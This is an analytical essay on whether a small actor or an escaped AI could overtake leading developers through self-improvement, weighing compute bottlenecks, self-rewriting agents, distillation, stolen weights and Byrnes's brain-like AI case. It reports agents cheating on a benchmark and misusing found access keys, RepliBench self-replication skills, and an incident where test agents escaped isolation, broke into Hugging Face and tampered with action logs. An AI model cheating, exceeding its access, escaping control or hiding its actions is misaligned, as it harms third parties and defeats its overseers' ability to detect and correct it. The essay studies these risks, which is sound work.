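If σ is close to zero, extra AI researchers would mostly wait for experiments to finish. This would prevent the larger side from getting further ahead through a software explosion, but the small actor would also lose its main way to catch up. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem. An improvement that reduces the compute needed for experiments also reduces the compute needed for full training runs, so developers can train more capable models, and the experiments relevant to those models need as much compute as before.

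A small actor could avoid this limit by experimenting only on small models, because it could run many tests at their full size. But those tests would help it overtake the larger side only if the best ideas could make small models competitive with much larger ones.

### Which discoveries appear on small hardware

The history of language models suggests that the biggest improvements have helped large developers most. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of a widely used estimate that a developer in 2023 could match a 2012 model with about 1/22,000 of the training compute. Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced this gain in efficiency.

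They first changed one component at a time in a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7. Adding estimates from other research for improvements they did not test still gave less than a hundredfold gain, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

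Next they compared two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, which was common in language models before 2017, and the transformer, which most language models now use. A tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable part of the model's error by about 19% for transformers and 14% for LSTMs. This difference builds up as developers add compute. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of performance, and about a 29th to reach a higher level. If the trend holds at the training budgets of 2023, the transformer would need about a 350th.

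The other improvement that depended on size was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which brought another 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and these two improvements made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At the small end of their range, they estimate total progress might have been only about 20-fold. If hardware followed Moore's law, it improved by more than that in a decade.

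It can be hard for a researcher with little compute to tell how much an idea will matter at scale. On a small machine, the transformer would have looked like a good idea but not one that could change the whole field. Some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a small actor would probably reject them. Even if the small actor recognised such an idea, it would get only a small part of the benefit, while a larger rival that learned of the idea could use it in full.

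Estimates of whether self-improvement can sustain itself also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training efficiency and research effort both grew threefold a year, which gives a return to research of 1. They also report Gundlach's lower estimates of efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. With the same growth in effort, those rates would give returns of about 0.83 and 0.37. The lower rates cover only initial training, but they suggest that returns measured at leading companies may not apply to a small actor's research.

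There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted equations to the published results of past models and found that any change over time in the benefit of extra compute was negligible. However, budgets and methods improved together in those years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues separated them by running their own experiments, but their models had at most 29 million parameters (the learned numbers in a model), so their figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. Changing the difference between the two trends by 25% gives a total gain of anything from 485 to about 36,000 times, and changing it in another way gives a much wider range.

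Their methods also weaken the case that small actors must miss such discoveries. They ran their final experiments over three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a much older processor than the H100. This was enough to show that transformers gain more from extra compute, because the experiments tested each design at many sizes instead of one. But they knew in advance which comparison to make. A small actor would have to run the same tests on many ideas before it found one as good as the transformer.

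### Ways around the shortage

Extrapolation is the most direct way to avoid large experiments. Researchers already use very small training runs to predict how larger ones will perform, and Chan and colleagues expect that more research could improve these predictions. If a developer can learn as much from an experiment a thousand times smaller, it can run a thousand of them with the computing power one large experiment would need. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model, but they assume that the reduction in size stays constant. An AI system that kept getting better at extrapolation could keep learning more from the same processors, and their pessimistic result would no longer follow. To run as many experiments as a rival with 60,000 times the hardware, a small actor would need to rely on experiments 60,000 times smaller.

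Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only until it outgrows the developer's training compute, after which further ideas do nothing until the developer gets more chips. But they point out that large companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because those were the ones they wanted. An AI with a small, fixed supply of compute would have a reason to search for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as university researchers sometimes do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, so the historical record may be a poor guide to what a determined small actor could find. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, similarly argues that the same evidence can support an argument for or against a software explosion, depending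 on the rest of the model.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models a slower route for small developers, in which better hardware and algorithms eventually let low-budget systems catch up with the leading ones. It argues that this would happen even if some improvements favoured large models. Catching up could take much longer if leading companies kept their discoveries secret, but in the model it still happens in the long run as long as some progress reaches everyone. This progress helps all small developers at once, and it lets them approach the leaders but doesn't give any of them a way to overtake.

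Developers can also improve a model after its initial training by giving it better tools, training it further on particular tasks, or teaching it to reason for longer before it answers. Chan and colleagues suggest that repeated improvements like these might avoid some long training runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute.

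This saving has a serious drawback for a small actor, because reasoning models use more compute each time they run. If a model used ten times as many tokens for a day of research, the eight-processor server would support 33 researchers instead of 330. Some improvements that take little compute also offer only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a processor. If it already uses half of the processor's capacity, perfect code could only double the speed of the calculations.

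All these limits apply to AI built roughly as it is now. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, which may need only a single gaming processor.

### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence would come from inside the leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company randomly varies how much labour and compute its research teams get. The company could use AI labour to keep the cost down. If teams with twice the labour and no extra compute progressed almost as fast as teams with twice of both, thinking could replace many experiments. If they barely progressed faster than before, compute would be the limit. More cheaply, the company could ask research managers how much difference each change would make, though their guesses could be wrong.

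Such a test would also have to cover models of several sizes. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict because nobody knows whether larger models need larger experiments, and a trial at one size could not answer that. Yearly figures for each company's research compute would also help, since they could replace the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute.

A company could test the small actor's position more directly by giving an AI system eight processors and several months to improve a training method, then using the result to train models a thousand times larger than those the system had worked with. If the discoveries still helped at that scale, a small amount of hardware would be enough to find good ideas, though not to make full use of them. If the AI also kept improving small models at a steady or rising rate, that would greatly weaken the case for a compute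 bottleneck. If its progress stopped after a few weeks, as that of METR's agents did after a few thousand dollars of spending, a small actor would need more chips or a new idea from elsewhere to keep improving its AI.

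## What can a small actor build or acquire today?

A small actor can download a capable model, rent processors by the hour and copy published methods. Research teams with similar resources have built AI systems that improve a training program, train other models or rewrite some of their own code. Their experiments show how far self-improvement gets on a few processors and where it still depends on larger developers' work.

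### The gap in hardware

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu AI are established companies that train their own large models, so a small actor would have far less hardware than they do.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the price of renting one H100 processor as $2.50 to $3 an hour. At $3, a person with $10,000 could rent eight for about 17 days, and three people could rent 300 around the clock for about $8 million a year. Epoch AI expects the leading developers soon to have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of processors. A data centre with two million would have almost 7,000 times as many as those three people.

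Companies own most AI computing power. Epoch AI notes that American companies are building data centres on a larger scale than the government's Manhattan Project and Apollo Program at their peaks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies held about 80% of the computing power in its dataset in 2025, up from about 40% in 2019. So a "government-backed" system now usually belongs to a company, and a government would probably have to get the best AI from that company before using it against a small actor.

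### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models give a small actor a far better system than it could train itself. Epoch AI found that their lag behind the leading closed models has stayed roughly constant, even though the gap in training compute has grown.

The supply of open-weight models depends on what larger companies decide to release. Baidu switched to open weights after DeepSeek released its R1 model, while Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, and Meta has wavered between the two approaches. A company that stops releasing weights can't take back the ones people already have, but a small actor relying on those weights would fall behind as they aged.

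In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single high-end gaming processor matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The true lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks.

These lags measure only how good one copy of a model is. The larger side can also run many thousands of times more copies. One good copy may be enough for someone who wants to do damage, but to overtake the larger side, the small actor has to improve its downloaded model faster than the companies improve theirs.

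### Improving a small training program

Karpathy (2026), an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, published a simple tool for automated research. It gives an AI agent (a model that can use a computer to do a task) a program that trains a small language model on one processor. The agent changes the program, trains a model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result is better, and repeats. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, they made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster.

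If developers halve the compute needed for training every 4.5 months, as in the earlier calculations, they make a gain of this size about every three weeks. A small actor would outpace them all if it could repeat the gain every two days, but the agent started with a program that could still be improved, and each improvement it found left fewer to find.

Other experiments suggest that such gains can run out quickly. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents ran 75 experiments on Karpathy's task with one H100 and kept seven changes. One change nearly doubled the model's size and corrected how fast it learned, so the original program probably had some easy improvements left. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's closed models.

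*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a longer project in which an agent looked for better designs for image-recognition models. On a small, easy dataset it raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, but most of this came from a single early idea. In the last phase, on a much larger dataset, only 12% of the agent's 18 hypotheses succeeded. The team stopped the project after progress levelled off, because another week of H100 time was expected to add only about a quarter of a percentage point. People also decided when the agent should move to a harder problem or receive more tools.

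In all three cases, the agent improved a small model that could not take over the agent's job, so running for any longer would not have made the agent a better researcher.

### AI systems that train other models

PostTrainBench is a harder test. Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Rank and colleagues give an agent a raw model with up to about 4 billion parameters, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours, but no training data or starting code. The agent has to make the model as good as possible at one of seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice. The full benchmark combines four raw models with the seven tests, and the final score is a weighted average of the results.

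The table gives some of the scores from March 2026 and later ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly the same in both sets (21.6 and 22.0), so the two sets are probably comparable.

| Who trained the models | Weights of the agent's model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (raw models) | – | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March | Closed | 23.2 |
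| GLM-5.2 | Open | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | Open | 39.0 |
| The models' own developers | – | 51.1 |

By November 2026, an open-weight model had scored well above the best closed model from March. In this kind of research, the leading companies were therefore less than eight months ahead of what anyone can download.

The March scores overstate how good the agents were. Rank and colleagues found that the raw models scored 18.1 when they saw a few worked examples before each question, so an agent could raise a model's score a lot just by teaching it the right answer format. The later scores are too high for formatting alone to explain.

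TrainExplorer is a scaffold that makes an agent plan its experiments more carefully. One agent picks promising methods from a library of more than 300 research papers, and other agents test them by changing one part of the training process at a time. On one of the four raw models, the score dropped from 37.8 to 32.5 when the researchers removed the planning stage. So part of TrainExplorer's gain came from published human research, which every developer can use.

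The results are best on narrow tasks. With TrainExplorer, the agent's models scored 92 on the test of software tools, while the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 85. In competition mathematics, the agent's models scored 11 and the developers' versions scored 29. The comparison favours the agents because they could prepare a model for a single test, while the developers wanted models that were good at many things. But a small actor might also want only one skill. If that skill were useful for an attack, the actor could do damage with a model that was worse than its rivals' at almost everything else.

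Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating to raise their scores, either by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training one. Their benchmark uses another AI model to check for cheating, and gives agents that cheat the score of the raw model. A small actor that let its AI run unsupervised could have the same problem, and might see scores rise for months before finding out that the system had not improved.

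### Teaching a small model to do the research

The agents in these tests were much larger than the models they trained. For recursive self-improvement, an agent would have to train its own successor. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) take a step in this direction in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, where they make a small model better at training other models.

One team trained an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on recordings of stronger models. The team built 281 practice tasks from published research, recorded the stronger models working on them, and discarded every session that contained certain common mistakes or failed to improve the model being trained in that session. Training on the remaining 324 sessions raised the Qwen model's PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0, about level with GLM-5.2 in the same set of tests, even though the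 models it learned from were weaker than GLM-5.2.

A few hundred examples were enough to close most of the gap to much larger models, which is encouraging for a small actor. How the examples were selected mattered as much as the examples themselves. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53 when the researchers applied both filters, but only 31 or 26 when they applied one.

The gain came from other models, though, and the small model had the same limits. The teachers rarely made progress on difficult mathematics, so few of those sessions passed the filters, and the small model remained weak at it. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, improved less, from 7.7 to 16.5. Gao and colleagues did not have their model train an improved version of itself and left that for later work. Until someone does this over several rounds, we don't know whether the second round would bring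 as much improvement as the first.

Research of this kind costs little by a company's standards, and most of the money goes on processors. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day project in which AI agents did post-training research for about $11,800, of which $10,800 paid for processors. The agents were working only about 9% of the time, and the processors were almost never idle waiting for them, so faster agents would hardly have helped, though smarter ones might have chosen better experiments.

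### AI systems that rewrite their own code

A system can also improve its scaffold without changing its weights. This is the cheapest form of self-improvement, and the only one here in which the improved system carries out the next round of improvement.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a coding agent that had only two simple tools. In each round, the agent studied the tasks it had failed, chose a feature that might help, and added it to its own code. The researchers then tested the new version and stored it in an archive if it could still edit code. Later rounds could start from any version in the archive, including weaker ones that might lead to something better. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%. It also solved 31% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, up from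 14%.

The experiment contains some evidence that the gains compounded. In a second version, the original agent made all the changes, so earlier improvements couldn't help it make later ones. The agents it produced improved at first, but progress soon tapered off. The self-improving version got further, as we would expect if better agents were also better at improving agents.

However, the system ran on a Claude model that it could not change. It learned to view files in smaller pieces, edit them more precisely, and make several attempts and pick the best. Zhang and colleagues accept that the quality of the underlying model limits what such changes can achieve. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred substantial fees for using the model.

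By August 2026, a small actor could do without the closed model. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on eight H100s. Earlier systems of this type changed their code after looking at a single failure. This system also compares an agent's attempts at different tasks, and different agents' attempts at the same task, so it can distinguish a lasting weakness from bad luck. With 24 changes to its code, its score rose from 51% to 93% on a set of 60 Polyglot tasks, and from 68% to 78% on SWE-bench. The Polyglot run took 40 hours, which would cost about $1,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

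Of these experiments, this one is closest to the small actor in the classic story. The system used a model that anyone can download, ran on one server, and improved the code it used to improve itself. On Polyglot, it did better than GPT-5, a leading closed model from the year before.

Liu and colleagues also tried the agent that had gained 42 percentage points on Polyglot on two sets of unfamiliar software tasks. It gained 10 points on one, reaching 27%, and 13 on the other, reaching 55%. So the new code was useful elsewhere, but most of the gain on Polyglot did not carry over. We also can't tell from this experiment whether the system would have kept improving or had reached its limit, because its Polyglot score of 93% left little room to rise.

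Scaffold improvements also can't turn a model with 35 billion parameters into a leading one, because they only help it use the abilities it has. Ord likewise expects such improvements to run out soon if the rest of the system stays the same. A small actor could run this process for a week, but would then need to train a better model or get one from someone else.

### Learning from stronger models

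A small actor can improve its model through distillation, which means training it on answers collected from a stronger model. Epoch AI guesses that this could let a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute, and with far less still if it cares only about a narrow skill.

Around 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. A server with eight H100s could generate that many in about 24 days, based on the earlier estimate of 170 million tokens a day. A closed model is harder to copy in secret, because its owner can see unusual use. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way.

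Smaller models can learn less from a larger "teacher" model through distillation. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 80% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters solved 73%, one with 7 billion solved 56%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind.

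The owner of the strongest model can limit what others learn from it by keeping it private or selling it only to chosen customers. Even a developer with full access probably can't copy all of a model's reasoning skill from its answers. To reason well on many kinds of task, a model usually needs to learn from its own trial and error, which requires suitable practice tasks and a lot of compute.

A small actor could also copy a leading developer's methods instead of its model's answers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less training compute. But even a developer that knew every detail of a new model on its release day would have to train its own. If that took three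 months, in Epoch AI's example, the leader would move further ahead in the meantime.

Epoch AI concludes that none of these methods is likely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, although it stresses that the evidence is weak. The small actor's shortage is hundreds or thousands of times greater than that. Distillation and copying could give the small actor a system capable enough to be dangerous, but it would still be behind the developers it copied.

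### Stolen weights and other people's processors

Stealing the weights of a leading model would immediately close the gap in ability. There is little public evidence about how hard this is, since neither thieves nor victims have much reason to describe a theft in detail.

A stolen model would soon be out of date. If the developer keeps doubling the quality of its software every 4.5 months, its newest system will be four times as efficient as the stolen one after nine months. To keep up, the thief would have to improve the model. The experiments described above offer little help with that, because the models that agents trained in PostTrainBench had at most about 4 billion parameters, and a leading model can be more than a hundred times as large. The thief could improve the model's scaffold with less computing power, but would still need enough hardware to run the model many times.

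Renting is the simplest way to get more processors. It requires money and, for large orders, a supplier willing to serve an unknown customer. Chinese developers have far more money and better connections than a group of three people. They already use rented and smuggled chips to get round American export controls, but Epoch AI still expects those controls to hold them back for the next two or three years.

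An attacker could instead use processors or AI services without paying. Rank and colleagues found that some agents in PostTrainBench did this on a small scale, using access keys they had come across to generate training data with a commercial model without authorisation. A few stolen keys might give an attacker enough computing power for useful experiments. But to match a data centre with two million processors, an attacker would have to take over a similar number of machines without their owners noticing.

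Hijacked machines would also be scattered, and training works best when processors are close together and can exchange results quickly. Developers have found ways to reduce the amount of data exchanged. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 groups of processors across three continents, using data-centre hardware supplied by willing partners. A network of hijacked home computers would have slower connections and less memory, and would lose machines whenever their owners switched them off or removed the malware. An attacker could more easily use such a network for work that divides into separate pieces, such as running many copies of a small model.

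### If the small actor is an escaped AI

An escaped AI would be as short of hardware as a human small actor, and it would also have to find a place to run. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the skills this would take. It divided self-replication into four parts: getting money and other resources, copying the model's weights out of its owner's systems, setting up the copy on new hardware, and keeping it running.

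Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many suppliers require and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that these models could not yet replicate by themselves but were improving quickly. Current models are far more capable than the five tested.

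In July 2026, AI agents showed some of these abilities outside a planned test. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 agents, which it had meant to keep apart from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

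METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. According to OpenAI's report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not learn until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

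The incident weakens the argument that someone would notice an escape at once. Hundreds of agents worked together on something their developer had not asked for, and the developer did not trace the attack to them until a week later. The incident also shows that AI systems can do real damage without seeking power, since these agents were apparently trying to understand a test better.

It is much weaker evidence that an escaped AI could survive on its own. The agents got out of their test environment, but Chan and colleagues describe running for long outside a developer's own infrastructure as a future possibility for more capable systems. As long as the agents ran on OpenAI's processors, OpenAI could shut them down. To count as a small actor here, they would have had to copy their weights to other machines, pay for those machines or hide on them, and keep running after OpenAI responded.

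After that, they would have the same problem as three people with stolen weights: an excellent model but little hardware to run or improve it. An escaped AI might be better than people at moving between machines and working without rest, but this would give it no advantage over a developer that could run far more copies of the same system.

### Copying in the other direction

Any method that helps a small actor learn from the leaders can also help the leaders learn from the small actor. Epoch AI notes that the largest developers still follow academic research and can study any model whose weights are public. Researchers also move in both directions, but the largest companies pay more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A company that learned of a small team's discovery could try to hire the people who made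 it.

The scaffold experiments show how easily a stronger system can use an advance made by a weaker one. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, the code that their small Qwen model had written for Polyglot, and it solved 97% of the full set of tasks without further work on the code. Zhang and colleagues moved their agent's code from the older Claude model to a newer one. The newer model solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original simple code and almost 60% with the improved code, which was more than the older model had reached with the code it had written for itself.

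A small actor could try to keep its advances secret. But if its AI runs on a company's servers, the actor shares part of its research with that company in every request. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own hardware, though that model would be weaker. It also has to avoid uses that would reveal the advance, such as selling a service that is suddenly much better than expected. This makes it harder to earn money for more processors.

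Small developers have one advantage in the search for new methods. A shortage of compute pushes them to look for savings, and a failed experiment costs them less than a failed training run costs a leading company. DeepSeek became known for methods that save compute, and Epoch AI estimates that it trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for its first reasoning model, although the OpenAI figure is largely a guess. In Epoch AI's view, most major advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, have still come from the companies with the most compute. But it thinks another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could let a developer with a tenth of the compute compete with the leaders.

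## Could one discovery make up for a lack of resources?

A single discovery could let a small actor overtake the larger side, but it would have to be much bigger than the ones AI companies usually make. Another breakthrough like reasoning models might make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but three people with one rented server have tens of thousands of times less compute than OpenAI. They would need an AI that learns with far less compute than current systems, and would have to use it before anyone else worked out the method.

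### Few large insights or many small ones

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors looking at a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that can each improve the others. It plans to keep them private, use them to make better ones, and enter the market only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

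Hanson also gave a real example, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. By 1962, Engelbart understood that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years before most people had heard of them. The team used its own tools to improve them, but it never became radically productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved Engelbart, because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

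Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved only a small part of the work. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate gives an example. If tools account for 5% of a team's performance, making them 50% better raises its performance by 2.5%. If they account for half, the same improvement raises it by 25%. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste a sentence but not improve the brain that thought of it. An AI that improved its own thinking would be working on the part that matters most.

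The same reasoning also counts against small teams. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive gives it 0.5% more progress, since the rest still comes from outside. To pull ahead, its AI would have to take over the work that thousands or millions of engineers now do elsewhere.

According to Hanson, the best competitor gets further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead is smaller when competitors can learn about one another's work or depend on one another for supplies. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information leaked. He therefore expected the next great change to be shared too. In his own scenario, where companies copy human brains into software, he found it hard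 to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

One piece of Yudkowsky's evidence for large insights was the human brain, which is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and seems to have much the same architecture, yet made humans enormously more capable. Hanson thought this was far too little evidence to show that evolution had not run into diminishing returns. He compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to that of a start-up that finds many models in which its sales explode, because such models are easy to invent but very few million-dollar investments earn billions.

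The development of language models partly supports both men. Two ideas produced most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, which looks like progress through a few large insights. But the ideas spread, and the companies with the most hardware gained the most from them, as Hanson would have expected.

### Byrnes's case for a small team

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025, with additions in July 2026) makes the most detailed modern case for the small actor. He expects a small group to build superintelligence with almost no warning, using a new kind of AI and very little hardware.

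He starts from the claim that large language models will never be able to carry out certain long projects by themselves, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. He thinks better tools and further training won't change this. He states this belief in the post without defending it.

People can carry out such projects, so some algorithm must be able to. Byrnes argues that it could be fairly simple, based on the cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the human genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, which had little to do with life on the African savannah. Scientists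 have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but none of these theories has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning method has yet to be discovered.

This is his most fully argued and most convincing step. The brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible without a data centre, but it is weaker evidence of how hard the method is to find or how well it would run on computer chips.

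Byrnes guesses that one gaming processor would be enough both to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 calculations, based on his figure of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. He says the guess rests largely on opinions about what the brain computes and how, and he leaves its defence to other work.

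In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and to finish training in a couple of weeks. That roughly fits his other guess, under which training would take about three weeks if the processors ran at full speed. At the more realistic speed used earlier for a server, training would take about three months and cost roughly $70,000 in rent. A small team could afford the rent in either case.

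Byrnes then estimates how much research would remain once the new AI did something impressive that language models could not. His answer is "maybe 0–30 person-years", whereas he says the authors of the *AI 2027* scenario expect the equivalent stretch to take millions. He gives several reasons for expecting the remaining work to be small:

- Language models become useful early by imitating human text, then have trouble going beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so it would look useless for much longer. If it could reach human understanding that way, Byrnes thinks it could go further with more training and little new research. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and soon passed the best human players.
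- Developers could give the AI more neurons than a brain, run it faster, or copy it and combine what the copies had learned.
- Once researchers understood the basic method, about 100,000 neuroscience papers could help them with the details.

These are reasons to expect less work than language models needed, but they don't give a specific number. Thirty person-years of work would take three people ten years. Byrnes allows zero to two years between the point where the method seems irrelevant and superintelligence. A team of three could finish within two years only if the remaining work came to six person-years or less, or if the AI did much of it.

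At the low end of his range, a single training run could take the AI from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week. It would not know everything yet, but it could surpass experts in a new subject after studying it for about a day.

Byrnes's account doesn't require recursive self-improvement. He uses Bostrom's idea that the speed of progress depends on how much effort developers put in relative to how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect language models to cause an intelligence explosion usually think that improvement will get harder but automated research will grow even faster. Byrnes thinks improvement would suddenly become easy, so ordinary human effort would be enough for fast progress. The AI could later speed up its own development, but this would only shorten the last part of an already short period. His prediction therefore doesn't depend on r being above 1, and the small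 actor wouldn't need to start with a self-improving system.

He estimates that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once they knew the method. He thinks the method will "probably" be discovered in 5 to 25 years, but admits that nobody knows. In the July 2026 addition, he responds to people who point to the many small improvements in language models. He considers that account somewhat misleading, and thinks it is partly true only because those models depend on data and compute in a way that a brain-like AI would not.

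In his main scenario, Byrnes expects the small team's AI to escape and pursue its own goals, so the small actor that takes over the world is the AI rather than the team.

### Why has nobody found it already?

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that a much better way to build AI would be worth a fortune, so someone should have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

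Suitcases are a weak comparison, because nobody was spending billions on improving them. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have long tried to prove and which carries a $1 million prize. The proof could still be short and simple, since many proofs look simple once someone has found them. The core of intelligence could likewise be simple but very hard to find.

Christiano's deeper argument is that a worse version of a powerful AI would come first. Before an AI reaches human level, developers can make up for what it lacks by running it faster, at larger scale and in many copies. This early version would be useful enough to attract investment, so the rest of the world would have time to adapt. In *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later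 discussed the essay at length.

Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck kept the new AI well below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, even though it already looked promising. He can't think what that bottleneck would be.

In a comment on Byrnes's post, a reader named Ryan suggests that the first working version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain. Researchers would take a while to close that gap, and until they did, the method would work only on large clusters. Ryan therefore expects someone with a big cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming processor. He also estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human level to far above the best players. Starting from Byrnes's ten H100s, that would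 mean either waiting a very long time or using 300 to 3,000 processors.

This gives the larger side the first chance to use the discovery, which is a serious problem for the small actor. Byrnes's partial answer is that he expects researchers to make the method efficient while everyone else still considers it irrelevant, since nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could shorten. But a company with hundreds of thousands of processors can try a speculative idea on a thousandth of them and still use more hardware than the small team has.

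Another commenter points out that evolution improves things in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain might therefore contain about 20 innovations that AI researchers would have to find one by one. Byrnes answers that an AI with only some of them would still do nothing that language models can't, so nobody would be impressed until the work was almost finished. A third reader supports him with the example of a steam engine, which inventors developed gradually from simpler machines. Someone who copies a modern one piece by piece, however, may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place.

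Both outcomes seem possible. Byrnes explains how a new method could remain unimpressive for a long time, but doesn't show that the final pieces would be easy to find. Ryan notes that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet developing that core took years of research.

### Would large companies get there first?

Language models might reach superintelligence before any other method does, in which case a small team with a clever new method would arrive too late. Byrnes doesn't believe language models will ever reach superintelligence, and says we should find out quite soon.

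The companies' language models could also discover the new method, but Byrnes expects them to help researchers roughly as programming libraries and search engines do, rather than become researchers themselves. He isn't sure this matters, because his main concern is what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

A small actor's chances against the larger side depend heavily on who makes the discovery. If a company's AI finds the method, the company gets it first and has the hardware to use it. The comparison with search engines has also become harder to defend since 2025, now that Anthropic, by its own figures, leaves about a quarter of its research and development to AI with only high-level supervision. Much of this work may be routine, and it is still some way from inventing a new kind of AI. But if AI does more of the search for new ideas each year, a small team becomes less likely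 to make the discovery first.

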